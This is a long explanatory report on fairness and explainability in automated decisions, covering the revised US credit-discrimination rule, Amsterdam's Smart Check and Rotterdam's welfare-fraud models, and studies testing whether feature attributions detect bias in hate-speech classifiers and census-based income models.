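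Courts can still disagree with the CFPB, since a 2024 Supreme Court ruling made judges responsible for deciding what a statute means. The National Fair Housing Alliance and others sued on May 27 to overturn the rule. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Advocacy groups and private companies file lawsuit against revised ECOA rule* (2026) lists SolasAI, one of the seven companies in the FinRegLab study, among the plaintiffs. The plaintiffs did not ask the court to suspend the rule in the meantime, and the judge scheduled written arguments from September into December.

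Several other laws still cover effects:

| Loan | Can an unintended disparity still be illegal? |
|---|---|
| Mortgage, home equity loan or loan for home improvements | Yes, under the Fair Housing Act |
| Personal loan, credit card or car loan, federal law | Not on the CFPB's reading |
| Personal loan, credit card or car loan, state law | In some states, including New Jersey |

The Department of Housing and Urban Development proposed in January 2026 to repeal its regulation on discriminatory effects in housing, but an agency cannot undo the Supreme Court's 2015 decision. Massachusetts, California, New York and Illinois also have strong laws against credit discrimination. In Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), a law firm that defends the rule lists personal loans among the products most affected and says that much of the legal risk has moved to the states. A national lender may therefore still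 have to test for disparities.

### Does direct use now matter more?

Under the CFPB's interpretation, anyone bringing a federal discrimination claim over a personal loan must show that the discrimination was intentional. Evidence that a model directly uses a protected attribute therefore matters more than it did before, relative to statistics about outcomes. If changing only an applicant's recorded sex changes the price of the loan, the lender will have difficulty arguing that the practice is neutral.

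But a lender that leaves race and sex out will always pass this check, and so would the model that scores people as 49 − 8N. People could take a Shapley value of zero for race as reassuring evidence even when that result was guaranteed. A plaintiff's expert could make the opposite mistake by calculating the correlated version, getting −1.6 for race and presenting it as proof that the model uses race directly.

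For proxies, the issue is now why the lender included a feature in the model. An attribution can show that neighbourhood accounts for most of a racial gap, but evidence of why the lender chose to use neighbourhood is more likely to be in emails, meeting notes and records of rejected alternatives. A lender that received such an attribution and kept the feature might have to explain why, though knowing about an effect is different from wanting it. Some commenters asked the CFPB to state that statistical imbalances alone cannot prove intentional discrimination, but it declined and left the matter to the courts.

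State attorneys general and consumer groups argued in their comments that intent is especially hard to prove when a model makes the decision. The fintech audit supports them, since it found that women were overcharged but nothing in it suggests that anyone at the platform meant to do so. One industry group replied that lenders already have every incentive to find and serve creditworthy borrowers. That incentive had not corrected the platform's prices for women, even though a competitor with a better estimate of their risk could have offered them cheaper loans.

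But supporters of the rule can cite the same audit. The only correction Coots and colleagues tested was adding race and sex to the model, which was illegal under the old rule too. They suggest looking for permitted features that would close the gap, but do not know what those features might be or whether a lender could collect them. The effects test would have exposed the lender to a claim when it had no obvious way to fix the model.

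The change may also discourage the methods that did best in the FinRegLab study. Several of them use applicants' race or sex during training, though not when the model scores an applicant. FinRegLab had already listed whether this is legal as a question for regulators. The CFPB now warns that the effects test can lead lenders to treat similar people differently by race to even out results, which it calls "the exact conduct the Equal Protection Clause forbids". A cautious lender might apply that warning to methods that penalize gaps between groups during training. It looks safer to search for models without group information and compare their disparities only at the end, although choosing among them still takes race into account.

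Even measuring a disparity requires some estimate of who belongs to which group. Without such estimates, neither the platform nor Coots and colleagues could have compared returns by race. Lenders asked the CFPB to confirm that they may continue to estimate applicants' race to check their own compliance. The CFPB declined to add this to the regulation, saying the necessary guidance would be too detailed.

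## Amsterdam's welfare model: readable, without protected attributes, and still uneven

US lenders have to estimate an applicant's race before they can measure a racial disparity, but Amsterdam's welfare department already had records of its applicants' sex, age and nationality. It used them to test Smart Check, a model for choosing which benefit applications to investigate. The department kept all three attributes out of the model's inputs and chose a type of model that people can read, but Smart Check still made more mistakes about some groups than others. The city corrected part of this imbalance, but the opposite imbalance appeared when the model began screening real applicants.

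### Choosing whom to investigate

When someone in Amsterdam applies for social assistance, a caseworker checks the application and can pass it to investigators, who may demand bank statements, summon the applicant or visit the home unannounced. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to figures from Harry Bodaar, a policy adviser to the city. He gave them for Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by MIT Technology Review, the newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw.

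In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check to take over the caseworker's first screening. The city wanted to investigate fewer people and find serious errors in a larger share of the cases it investigated. One internal document projected savings of €2.4 million a year and up to 125 fewer residents facing debt collection. The model had to predict whether an application was "investigation-worthy", which is broader than fraud because it includes honest mistakes.

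The city had good reason to want a readable model. The national government had used an algorithm to draw up risk profiles of parents who received childcare benefits. The government wrongly accused nearly 35,000 of them of fraud and resigned over the scandal in 2021. Amsterdam had once used a "Fraud Scorecard" that treated education, neighbourhood, parenthood and gender as risk factors. For Smart Check, the developers chose an explainable boosting machine, the kind of additive model that Caruana's team had built for pneumonia. Applications that scored above 0.56, on a scale from 0 to 1, were candidates for investigation.

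The model used 15 features, including earlier benefits, total assets and the number of addresses on file. The developers left out gender and nationality, as well as postcodes, which can be proxies for ethnic background. An early version included year of birth. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, the developers removed it after the Participation Council, an advisory body of benefit recipients and their representatives, objected that treating age as a risk factor for fraud was discriminatory.

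*Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the national Algorithm Register of government algorithms, says that staff received a label for each application, "investigation-worthy" or not, and could see which data had led to it. The entry does not specify whether they saw how much each feature had added to the score, which an additive model can supply exactly. One enforcement employee checked whether a flag made sense, another investigated, and someone from a different department decided on the benefit. Staff were trained by the city not to trust the label too readily and could also refer applications the model had not flagged.

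### Labels made by caseworkers

The developers trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. More than half of these cases were labeled "investigation-worthy", although caseworkers flagged only about 7% of beneficiaries, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. The city admitted that the labels were open to subjective interpretation.

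Sennay Ghebreab of the University of Amsterdam, whose lab the city consulted, warns that a model can learn caseworkers' past mistakes about an ethnic group as if they were facts about that group. In an invented example, investigators examine 100 Dutch and 100 non-Dutch applicants, and 40 in each group have made a serious error. If the investigators also mislabel 6 correct Dutch applications and 18 correct non-Dutch ones, the labeled error rates are 46% and 58%. Even without a nationality field, the model can reproduce part of this difference through proxies. Testing it on more cases with the same kind of labels would hide the problem, because predictions that match the mistaken labels would count as correct.

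A model can learn a bias even if every label is correct, because caseworkers also choose whom to investigate. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 applicants have made a serious error, among both Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. Caseworkers are quicker to suspect the Dutch, so they investigate 160 of them and find 80 errors. They investigate only 120 non-Dutch applicants and also find 80. The error rate among those investigated is 50% for the Dutch and 67% for the others. A model trained on these cases learns that non-Dutch applicants are riskier, although both groups have the same overall error rate and the caseworkers were more suspicious of the Dutch.

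### The bias test before the pilot

The city ran its first model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Staff re-examined the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people without Dutch citizenship about 30% more often than Dutch citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people with a Western one. It also wrongly flagged men 14% more often than women.

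Reporters at Lighthouse wanted to check other measures of fairness, but privacy law prevented the city from giving them individual records. They sent their tests to the city, which ran them on the real data and returned totals for each group. The results therefore depend on whether the city ran the tests correctly, and the city could not exactly reproduce some of its own earlier figures. The results for the first model were as follows.

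| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Mistaken flags as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Mistaken flags as a share of applicants with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Mistaken flags as a share of all flags | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Depending on the measure, the model was about 30% or 70% more likely to wrongly flag a non-Dutch applicant than a Dutch one. But a larger share of its flags on Dutch applicants were mistaken. The percentages also imply that 60% of the non-Dutch applicants in these data, and 47% of the Dutch, counted as worth investigating.

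The city chose to equalise mistaken flags as a share of all applicants in each group, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. This measure is also practical, because it requires checking only the people the model flags. But applicants with nothing to investigate can still be flagged more often in a group where they make up a smaller share. If mistaken flags had been 13.7% of all applicants in both groups, the model would still have flagged 34% of non-Dutch applicants with nothing to investigate, compared with 26% of Dutch ones.

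The city also tested its caseworkers, which agencies rarely do before introducing a model. The caseworkers wrongly flagged women and Dutch applicants more often, so the model had not simply copied their pattern of mistakes. As in the example above, training a model on the choices of caseworkers who suspect the Dutch too readily could reverse that pattern, but there may be other causes.

### Reweighting the training data

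To correct the model, the developers changed how much each training case counted. Among applicants worth investigating, they gave more weight to those with a Western nationality and less to those with a non-Western nationality. They did the opposite for the other applicants.

A common way to set such weights is to take the number of cases there would be if nationality and label were unrelated, and divide it by the actual number. Suppose 40 of 100 Western applicants and 60 of 100 non-Western applicants have the label. If nationality made no difference, 50 in each group would have it.

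| | Investigation-worthy | Not investigation-worthy |
|---|---|---|
| Western | 50 / 40 = 1.25 | 50 / 60 = 0.83 |
| Non-Western | 50 / 60 = 0.83 | 50 / 40 = 1.25 |

After weighting, half of each group counts as worth investigating. A feature that predicted the label only because it carried information about nationality no longer helps the model. Like Grabowicz and colleagues' method, reweighting requires the protected attribute only for training. It treats the whole difference in labels between groups as an error, so if one group did make more serious mistakes, reweighting would hide that too.

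In the city's tests, the reweighted model wrongly flagged almost equal shares of Western and non-Western applicants, as intended, and was 20% more accurate than the caseworkers. The city did not try to correct the imbalance between men and women, which remained. Lighthouse Reports also looked at parenthood, which the city had not, and found that the first model had wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other applicants and that reweighting widened this gap.

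The gap in the share of flags that were mistaken also grew. Lighthouse calls such trade-offs mathematically guaranteed, which is too strong. As in the lending example, the measures cannot all be equal across groups, but several can improve together. For example, if the first model had mistakenly flagged fewer non-Dutch applicants, three of the four gaps in the table of measures would have narrowed.

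### The 2023 pilot

The city then used the reweighted model to screen nearly 1,600 real applications. The screening ran from April to August 2023 according to openresearch.amsterdam, or from June to August according to Lighthouse. At their usual rate of 7%, caseworkers would have flagged about 110 of these applications. The model was supposed to reduce investigations but increased them, and Lighthouse found that the model's flags were hardly more likely to be right than the caseworkers' flags.

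The city's final evaluation was more favourable. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the model appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives. The two accounts are hard to reconcile. Lighthouse reported that the model had fully replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so the city could not compare the two methods on the same applications.

Lighthouse suspects that the threshold was too low. Because more than half of the training cases were investigation-worthy, the model overestimated how common such cases are. To correct a score for this, multiply its odds by the real odds of an investigation-worthy case and divide by the odds in the training data. If the real share were 7% and the training share 50%, a score of 0.56 would become

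(0.56 / 0.44) × (0.07 / 0.93) / (0.50 / 0.50) = 0.096

in odds, which is a probability of about 9%. The city could have dealt with the excess of flags by raising the threshold.

The errors also shifted to different groups. The model now wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. Raising the threshold would not necessarily have closed these gaps. Chance may explain part of them. Suppose the pilot had covered 800 women and 800 men, and the model had wrongly flagged 61 of the women and 50 of the men, a gap of 22%. A model equally likely to wrongly flag either sex would produce a gap at least that large in more than a quarter of such pilots. In its evaluation, the city called its bias analysis inconclusive.

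In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. The city could not be certain that the model avoided unintended discrimination, which was a condition for continuing. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about 12 more months to test and refine the model, but in April 2024 the city council backed the decision to stop. The city estimates it spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte.

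### What the curves could show

A reviewer could see exactly how each feature changed Smart Check's score and ask whether, for example, having more addresses should raise it. The city disclosed several versions of the model, and reporters used them to follow the score of an invented applicant. A reviewer could also confirm that the model did not directly use sex or nationality, and could find a sign of the excess flags in the model's constant, which reflects the share of cases worth investigating in its training data. Comparing that share with the caseworkers' 7% might have prompted someone to raise the threshold before the pilot.

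But the curves are the same for every applicant, so they cannot show for which groups the model makes more errors. If having several addresses raises the score and is more common among non-Dutch applicants, the feature raises that group's average, as years in job did for women in the invented loan model. The reviewer needs to know how common multiple addresses are in each group to calculate the size of this effect. The reviewer also needs to know how many of the flagged people in each group had made a serious error to find out whether the difference is justified. Reweighting changed the curves, but the new curves could not show whether the errors were now evenly spread across groups.

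Checking error rates reveals a problem only in the groups someone decides to check, which is how the city missed the problem among parents. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned before the pilot that equal treatment of migrants overall could hide unequal treatment of migrant women, or of those in certain postcodes. The rates also depend on human judgement, because a flag counts as mistaken only if the employee who re-examines the application decides it was.

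### Rotterdam's model

Rotterdam's earlier model did use personal characteristics. From 2017 to 2021, the city ranked its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients with a model of 500 decision trees and 315 features, including age, gender, marital status, command of Dutch and caseworkers' opinions of the recipients. The city investigated about 1,000 of the highest-ranked people a year. For an investigation published in 2023, Lighthouse Reports obtained the model and, because of a mistake by the city, its training data without the fraud labels. The reporters made two copies of the data, listed everyone as male in one and female in the other, and scored both. The model was 1.25 times as likely to flag people when they were listed as female. This proved that the model used gender directly, and the reporters didn't have to read the trees to find out.

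Changing one input also separates its effect from that of other features. Parents were 1.7 times as common in the high-risk group as in the data overall, but making everyone a parent of one child raised the number of high-risk people by only 9%. Other features partly hid the effect of gender. Women's actual scores were 0.01 higher than men's on average, but changing only gender produced a difference of nearly 0.02. The model had no field for ethnicity, but when the reporters changed about 20 language features together, people with poor Dutch were 2.22 times as likely to be high-risk as fluent speakers. A ranking of features by importance would have made these effects harder to notice. *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State* (van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes, 2025) reproduces part of the city's own ranking, in which sex comes 19th, with a tenth of the importance of age.

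This test can create unrealistic people, such as a 60-year-old with a small child, and it doesn't show which flags were mistaken. Without the labels, the reporters could not calculate the error rates that revealed the problem in Amsterdam. Their test would have found nothing in Smart Check, which has no input for sex or nationality to change. Rotterdam's own tests had also found bias that the city could not remove, and it suspended the model in 2021. The model was only 50% better at finding violations than random selection.

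### Whether any such model could be acceptable

Amsterdam defended Smart Check by comparing it with the city's caseworkers. Before the pilot, the city stated in the Algorithm Register that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics. After stopping the pilot, the city returned to that process, although its own analysis had found bias there too. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, finds this part of the decision difficult. Jiahao Chen, an AI ethics consultant, asks why people hold AI to a higher standard than human staff.

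The Participation Council's reasons for rejecting the model did not depend on such a comparison. Anke van der Vliet, one of its members, says it had always considered the existing process discriminatory as well. In March 2022 the council told the city to stop, arguing that running everyone's data through an algorithm was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. De Zwart told the city in November 2023 that it had not shown that it needed the model enough to justify the risk of automating unequal treatment. Better error rates would not resolve the privacy objection. *Applied and Filtered* (2026) recounts that in 2020 the District Court of The Hague stopped SyRI, a national system for detecting welfare fraud, after finding it unlawful under the article of the European human rights convention that protects private life.

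Others would accept such models under strict conditions. *Risicoprofilering heronderzoek bijstandsuitkering* (El Aazani, Dechesne and colleagues, 2023) sets out the advice of a committee that the nonprofit Algorithm Audit convened to consider Rotterdam's case. The committee wanted cities to be able to explain every selection and judged Rotterdam's training method too complex for that. It also recommended combining algorithmic profiling with expert-written profiles and random samples. Random samples would remove the bias from caseworkers choosing whom to investigate, though investigators could still mislabel the people in the sample.

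Smart Check would probably have come closer to meeting the committee's standard of explanation than Rotterdam's model, but a readable curve may not mean much to an applicant. In *Research into fair and explainable algorithms*, an article from the Dutch statistics office CBS, researcher Tessa Cramwinckel concludes that "explainable" usually means scientists can explain an algorithm to each other, not to ordinary citizens.

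People also disagree about which features are acceptable. The committee would bar sex, postcode and number of children but allow age, which Amsterdam had removed after the Participation Council called it discriminatory. The committee would allow more features if a city used profiling to offer help instead of to look for violations. De Zwart suggests an algorithm to find people who are entitled to assistance but have not applied for it. Bodaar says that Amsterdam will not use AI to evaluate welfare applicants again.

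## Hate-speech classifiers: can attributions find a bias that is measured independently?

Reviewers in Amsterdam could read every curve in Smart Check without seeing which groups it wrongly flagged more often. Many researchers expect more from explanations. In *A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI*, Deck, Schoeffer and colleagues (2024) sorted claims about explanations and fairness from 175 articles into seven types. They found many of the claims vague, unsupported by a reason why a given kind of fairness matters, or beyond what the methods can do.

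| Claim about explanations | An objection from the survey |
|---|---|
| They help achieve fairness (of no particular kind) | People can understand a model completely and still find it unfair |
| They let people report whether a model is fair | A low attribution for sex does not mean equal outcomes |
| They reveal where unfairness comes from | The answer depends on which definition of fairness the analyst chose |
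| They help reduce unfairness | Removing differences between groups can make a model worse for the smaller group |
| They inform people's judgement of fairness | They can also mislead it |
| They make people feel fairly treated | People may feel that way about an unfair model |
| They let people apply their own ideas of fairness | LIME and SHAP give few clues about whether outcomes are fair |

The second claim matters most for an audit. Deck and colleagues point out that a low attribution for a protected attribute isn't sufficient for equal treatment of groups, because proxies can carry the same information. It isn't necessary either, since a model may have to use the attribute to select the same share of each group when the true outcomes differ between them.

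These objections don't refute the narrower claim that attributions reveal whether a model *relies* on a protected attribute. To test that claim, researchers need a measure of reliance that doesn't come from the explanation. With text, they can get one easily by replacing the words that name a group and checking whether the prediction changes.

### Swapping the group in a comment

In *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) tested whether attributions can find an independently measured bias in hate-speech classifiers. (This is not the Wang team that built GAM Changer.) They used two public collections of online comments, Civil Comments and Jigsaw, which people had labelled toxic or not toxic. They chose comments that mention Black or white people, women or men, or Christians, Muslims or Jews, and left out comments with slurs, since a slur is legitimate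 evidence of toxicity.

The researchers tested five language models. They trained two older, smaller models, BERT and RoBERTa, on up to 8,000 labelled comments for each kind of bias. The other three, Llama3.2-3B-Instruct, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, are chatbots that they simply asked whether a comment was toxic. They also made less biased versions of the models, for example by balancing the training data or telling a chatbot not to rely on stereotypes.

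For each comment x, they measured what they call individual unfairness:

unfairness of x = | f(x) − average of f(x rewritten for each other group) |

Here f is the probability that the model assigns to the class it predicted for the original comment. Suppose a model rates a comment about Muslims 70% likely to be toxic. The figure falls to 52% if we swap in the word for Christians and to 60% if we swap in the word for Jews. The rewritten versions average 56%, so the unfairness is 14 points.

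The measure can miss bias. It takes the average before the absolute value, so if the rewritten versions had scored 60% and 80%, the unfairness would be zero although both swaps changed the prediction by 10 points. It also covers only the words that name a group. Wang and colleagues mention earlier research that found hate-speech classifiers biased against African-American English, and a model could have that bias even if the word "Black" had no effect on its predictions. The swap therefore comes close to a test for direct use of the protected attribute, but it does not detect reliance through dialect and other proxies.

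### Flagging biased predictions

The researchers then computed attributions for every word, using 16 variants of common methods. Occlusion hides one word at a time and records how much the probability changes. Gradient methods measure how sensitive the output is to tiny changes in the numbers that represent a word. Attention methods measure how strongly the model's layers link one word to others. KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values from a sample of word combinations.

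A gradient method produces a long list of numbers for each word, which the analyst has to reduce to a single number. The list's Euclidean length (the square root of the sum of squares) measures size but has no sign. The mean keeps a sign, but positive and negative entries cancel. For the list 3 and −4, the length is 5 and the mean is −0.5.

For each comment, Wang and colleagues took the largest absolute attribution among the words that name a group and correlated it with the comment's unfairness. A correlation of 1 would mean that the attribution predicts the effect of a swap perfectly, and 0 that it does not predict it at all. The table gives some results for race on Civil Comments.

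| Attribution method | BERT | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, size only | 0.66 | 0.26 |
| Attention | 0.62 | 0.14 |
| Integrated gradients, length | 0.57 | 0.25 |
| Gradient, length | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.21 | 0.02 |
| Gradient, mean | 0.06 | 0.06 |

Some attributions clearly find biased predictions, but the choice of method matters a great deal, and the best method differs between the two models. Squaring the correlation gives the share of variation in unfairness that a method accounts for, which is roughly 44% for the best method on BERT and 10% for the best on Qwen3-4B. Results on Jigsaw followed a similar pattern.

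An auditor couldn't have picked the right method by checking how faithfully each one described the model. Wang and colleagues measured faithfulness by masking the words that a method ranked highest and seeing how far the prediction fell. On BERT, a method called DecompX did best on this check, but its correlation with unfairness was only 0.40. Attention had a correlation of 0.62, despite doing much worse on the check.

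Even a modest correlation can be useful for sorting predictions. When the researchers split 4,000 of Qwen3-4B's predictions in half by gradient length, swapping the group changed the probability by an average of 5.02 points in the top half and 0.09 in the bottom half. The top half contained 98% of the measured unfairness, so a moderator short of time could have checked only those predictions.

Some of that success may have little to do with race. When a model is almost certain of its classification, changing any word barely changes the probability, so the gradient and the effect of a swap are both small. Gradient length could therefore identify uncertain predictions in general. Sorting the same comments by the model's uncertainty alone would show how much the attribution adds.

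Asking a chatbot whether predictions were biased worked far less well than splitting them by gradient length. When asked whether stereotypes had influenced its answers, Qwen3-4B flagged 86 of the 4,000. Swaps changed those 86 by less than 0.1 points on average and the others by 2.6. A larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, did better when it judged the same predictions. Swaps changed the 399 it flagged as biased by 4.4 points on average and the rest by 2.4.

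All these models are small by the standards of late 2026. Wang and colleagues also excluded models that write out their reasoning before answering, because attributions for those models pointed mostly to the reasoning rather than the comment.

### Choosing the fairer model

A company with several candidate classifiers might want to deploy the one with the lowest average attribution on group words. Wang and colleagues tested this way of choosing with seven versions of BERT and four ways of prompting Qwen3-4B. They ranked the versions by average attribution on group words in a few hundred comments and compared the ranking with the versions' average unfairness on separate test comments.

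No attribution method worked consistently. Measuring unfairness directly on the first set of comments was more reliable, and for the Qwen3-4B prompts it produced a perfect ranking.

Attributions can sort predictions but not models because sorting predictions only requires larger attributions to go with larger effects within one model. Comparing models also requires an attribution of a given size to correspond to the same effect in each. Suppose one model has attributions of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 on three comments, and swaps change its predictions by 4, 8 and 12 points. Another has attributions of 0.4, 0.8 and 1.2, and swaps change its predictions by 2, 4 and 6 points. The correlation is perfect within each model, but choosing the model with the lower average attribution would select the one that is twice as unfair. Wang and colleagues suspect a similar problem, since training a model to be less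 biased can also change how its attributions behave.

Measuring the bias directly, by swapping one group for another, also took less computation. Occlusion took 4.2 seconds per comment on Qwen3-4B because it runs the model again for every hidden word, while a swap needs one extra run for each other group. Both methods require a list of words that name groups, although the attributions did almost as well with a short list of pronouns as with 222 words for each gender.

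Gaps in error rates were much harder to predict. Neither the attributions nor direct measurement on the first set of comments did better than chance at ranking the versions by their later gaps. An auditor may need many more than 500 comments to compare error rates between groups.

### Training against the attribution

Attributions did better as a training tool. Wang and colleagues added a penalty to the quantity that training minimises:

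prediction error + α × average attribution on group words

They tried several values of α and kept the model with the best balance of accuracy and fairness. Earlier researchers had tuned α for accuracy alone and got worse results.

The penalty reliably narrowed the gap between groups in missed toxic comments. In one version, which penalised integrated gradients in BERT, the gap between comments about Black and white people fell from 8.9 to 2.1 points, while accuracy fell from 79.0% to 78.0%. The average effect of a swap fell from 3.6 to 3.0 points. But the gap in false alarms grew from 1.0 to 3.3 points, even in the model chosen to minimise it.

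A more direct approach had a larger side effect. The researchers trained BERT on extra copies of the comments with the groups swapped, which teaches it to ignore the group. BERT then relied less on the words for race, and the average effect of a swap fell from 3.2 to 0.5 points. But it treated comments about the two groups less equally, as the gap in missed toxic comments rose from 10 to 18 points.

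Deck and colleagues mention a possible reason. Hateful language differs depending on its target, so the same phrase can be an insult to one group and harmless when said of another. A model that ignores the group cannot use this difference. Some of the changes in prediction that a swap test counts as unfair may therefore be correct.

Training a model to lower an attribution score can also make that score less useful for later checks. In models trained to pay less attention to group words, attention became much worse at finding biased predictions, but occlusion and gradient length still worked. An auditor should therefore use a different attribution method from the one the developer used in training.

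### Six people and 48 comments

Wang and colleagues also ran a small test of whether explanations help people find bias. Six annotators looked at 48 comments that mention race, half classified by BERT and half by Qwen3-4B. They first judged each comment themselves, then saw explanations from three attribution methods and rated, from 1 to 5, how much the model seemed to depend on racial bias. The researchers correlated these ratings with the effect of swapping the group.

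The correlation was 0.43 for occlusion when the display showed only the size of each word's contribution, and 0.34 when it also showed the direction. It was 0.40 for attention and 0.25 for KernelSHAP. Four of the six annotators said displays without directions were more helpful. People rated explanations from a gradient method, shown by length, easiest to interpret, but the correlation for these was only 0.12.

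With 48 comments, a correlation of 0.43 is compatible with anything from about 0.2 to 0.6, so the order of the methods could easily change in a larger test. The annotators also never rated bias without seeing an explanation. Some may have guessed from the comments alone which ones a biased classifier would react to, and the test can't separate those guesses from the help the explanations gave.

### Census records with and without sex

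With tables of personal data, another check is to remove the protected attribute and retrain the model. In *Explanations as Bias Detectors*, Papanikou, Pla Karidi and colleagues (2025) trained random forests to predict high incomes from three sets of US census records. They compared the gap between men and women in favourable predictions with the gap in the average attribution for sex.

| Records | Gap in favourable predictions | The same, after removing sex | Gap in LIME attribution for sex | Gap in SHAP attribution for sex |
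|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1994 | 0.165 | 0.152 | 0.132 | 0.014 |
| California, 2023 | 0.108 | 0.064 | 0.116 | 0.076 |
| Louisiana, 2023 | 0.256 | 0.129 | 0.216 | 0.194 |

(A gap of 0.165 means that the model gave the favourable prediction to 16.5 percentage points more of the men than of the women.)

LIME ranks the three models in the same order as the gap in predictions. SHAP ranks the 1994 model last, although that model's gap is larger than California's. But SHAP's order matches how much the gap fell when the researchers removed sex (by 0.013, 0.044 and 0.127). In the 1994 records, marital status and relationship carry much of the same information as sex (one of the values for relationship is "husband"), so sex itself added little. On these three datasets, SHAP better indicated how much removing sex would reduce the gap and LIME better indicated the gap's size, but three cases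 are too few to establish a general rule.

After Papanikou and colleagues removed sex, the attributions for features correlated with it grew, as in the invented loan examples. Removing race from the 1994 model didn't narrow the racial gap in favourable predictions, which went from 0.099 to 0.102.

The way an analyst summarises the attributions also matters. When the researchers averaged the absolute values, as many importance charts do, sex looked almost equally important for men and women. The signed averages showed that sex raised men's predictions and lowered women's.

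Papanikou and colleagues conclude that attributions show signs of unfairness when outcomes are unequal. But every model they tested favoured men and white people, so the study can't show how often the same signs would appear for a fair model.

### Explanations that fit one group better

An explanation can also describe a model more accurately for one group than for another. In *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) measured fidelity separately for each group on four datasets, counting how often a simple stand-in model gave the same yes-or-no answer as the model it was meant to explain.

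For LIME explanations of a neural network that predicted incomes, this agreement differed by 21 percentage points between men and women. For a network that predicted whether law students would pass the bar exam, agreement for the racial group with the lowest agreement was 21 points below the average. The gaps were only 1 to 2 points for predictions of death in intensive care and of reoffending. They were also mostly smaller when the model was a logistic regression, which a linear stand-in can approximate more easily. The group with the worst explanations wasn't always the minority.

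SHAP had no gap when it used all the features, because its attributions are defined to add up to the prediction. Limiting the explanation to fewer features, as people often do to keep it readable, produced gaps for SHAP too.

For an auditor, the danger is that the stand-in looks fairer than the model. Balagopalan and colleagues proved a simple relation. If the stand-in's average error is its output minus the model's, then

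stand-in's gap between groups − model's gap between groups = difference between the groups in average error

Suppose a model approves 60% of men and 40% of women, while the stand-in approves 55% and 50%. The stand-in's average error is −5 points for men and +10 for women. The gap in approvals shrinks from 20 points to 5, and this 15-point drop equals the difference between the two errors.

A large gap in agreement doesn't necessarily have this effect, because errors in opposite directions cancel. For the income network, LIME's agreement differed by 21 points between the sexes, but its average error differed by only 0.8. LIME's individual explanations were much less reliable for one sex, but using them to estimate the overall gap would have given nearly the right answer.

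Training the stand-ins to do better on difficult cases or underrepresented groups reduced some of the gaps but did not remove them. To estimate the harm, the researchers simulated an admissions officer who relies on such explanations. The simulated officer made more than 200 wrong decisions among 60,000 law school applicants a year. This figure is only a rough indication because it depends on error rates from an experiment on a different task.

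### When two methods disagree

Data scientists often find that attribution methods disagree. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who use these methods at work. Twenty-two almost always apply more than one method to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One recalled a refused loan for which one explanation showed bankruptcy counting towards the refusal and another showed it counting against.

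Nearly all of them thought it pointless to compare the numbers themselves, because a LIME coefficient and a Shapley value measure different things. They compared which features came top, in what order and with which sign. Krishna and colleagues turned these habits into measures, the simplest of which is

feature agreement = number of features in both top-k lists / k

If two methods' top-five lists have three features in common, their agreement is 0.6. If race is on only one of the lists, only one of the methods will flag it.

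The researchers then showed 24 data scientists pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, the data scientists either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or did not know how to decide.

The two versions of the Shapley value disagreed about the loan applicant's race because one measures what the program does with an input and the other measures what race predicts. An auditor can settle that disagreement by deciding which of these matters. In the hate-speech study, however, the methods were meant to measure the same thing, and it took an independent measure, the swap test, to show which ones did it badly.

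A later paper, *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023), suggests avoiding the conflict by training networks so that different methods' explanations agree. It treats explanations as signals to use alongside other checks, and the amount of disagreement as something a developer can control. This training would spare users confusion, but two methods can agree and still be wrong.

### A Shapley value of zero for a model that uses sex

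Even an exactly calculated attribution can miss direct use. Suppose a lender's model uses only sex and whether an applicant works part-time. Half the applicants are women, half of each sex work part-time, and the predicted risks of default are these (the numbers are invented):

| | Part-time | Full-time |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 11% | 7% |
| Men | 9% | 13% |

The average risk is 10%, and a woman who works part-time has a risk of 11%. If sex enters the calculation first, the risk moves from 10% to the average for women, 9%, a change of −1 point. If part-time work enters first, the average for part-time workers is 10%, and adding sex raises it to 11%, a change of +1 point. Her Shapley value for sex is the average of these two changes, 0. But a man with the same job would have a risk of 9%, so being recorded as a woman raises her risk by 2 points.

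Changing her recorded sex and rerunning the model reveals this. The Shapley value does not show it because the calculation also includes full-time workers, among whom women have a lower risk than men.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that the problem is general among attribution methods that are both *complete* and *linear*. A method is complete if the attributions add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction for a comparison group. It is linear if, in a model that just adds up one curve per feature, each feature's attribution depends only on that feature's curve. Shapley values and integrated gradients have both properties.

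An additive model shows why these properties cause trouble. Let the applicant be 40 and the comparison group a single person of 60. Completeness and linearity then force the attribution for age to be

height of the age curve at 40 − height of the age curve at 60

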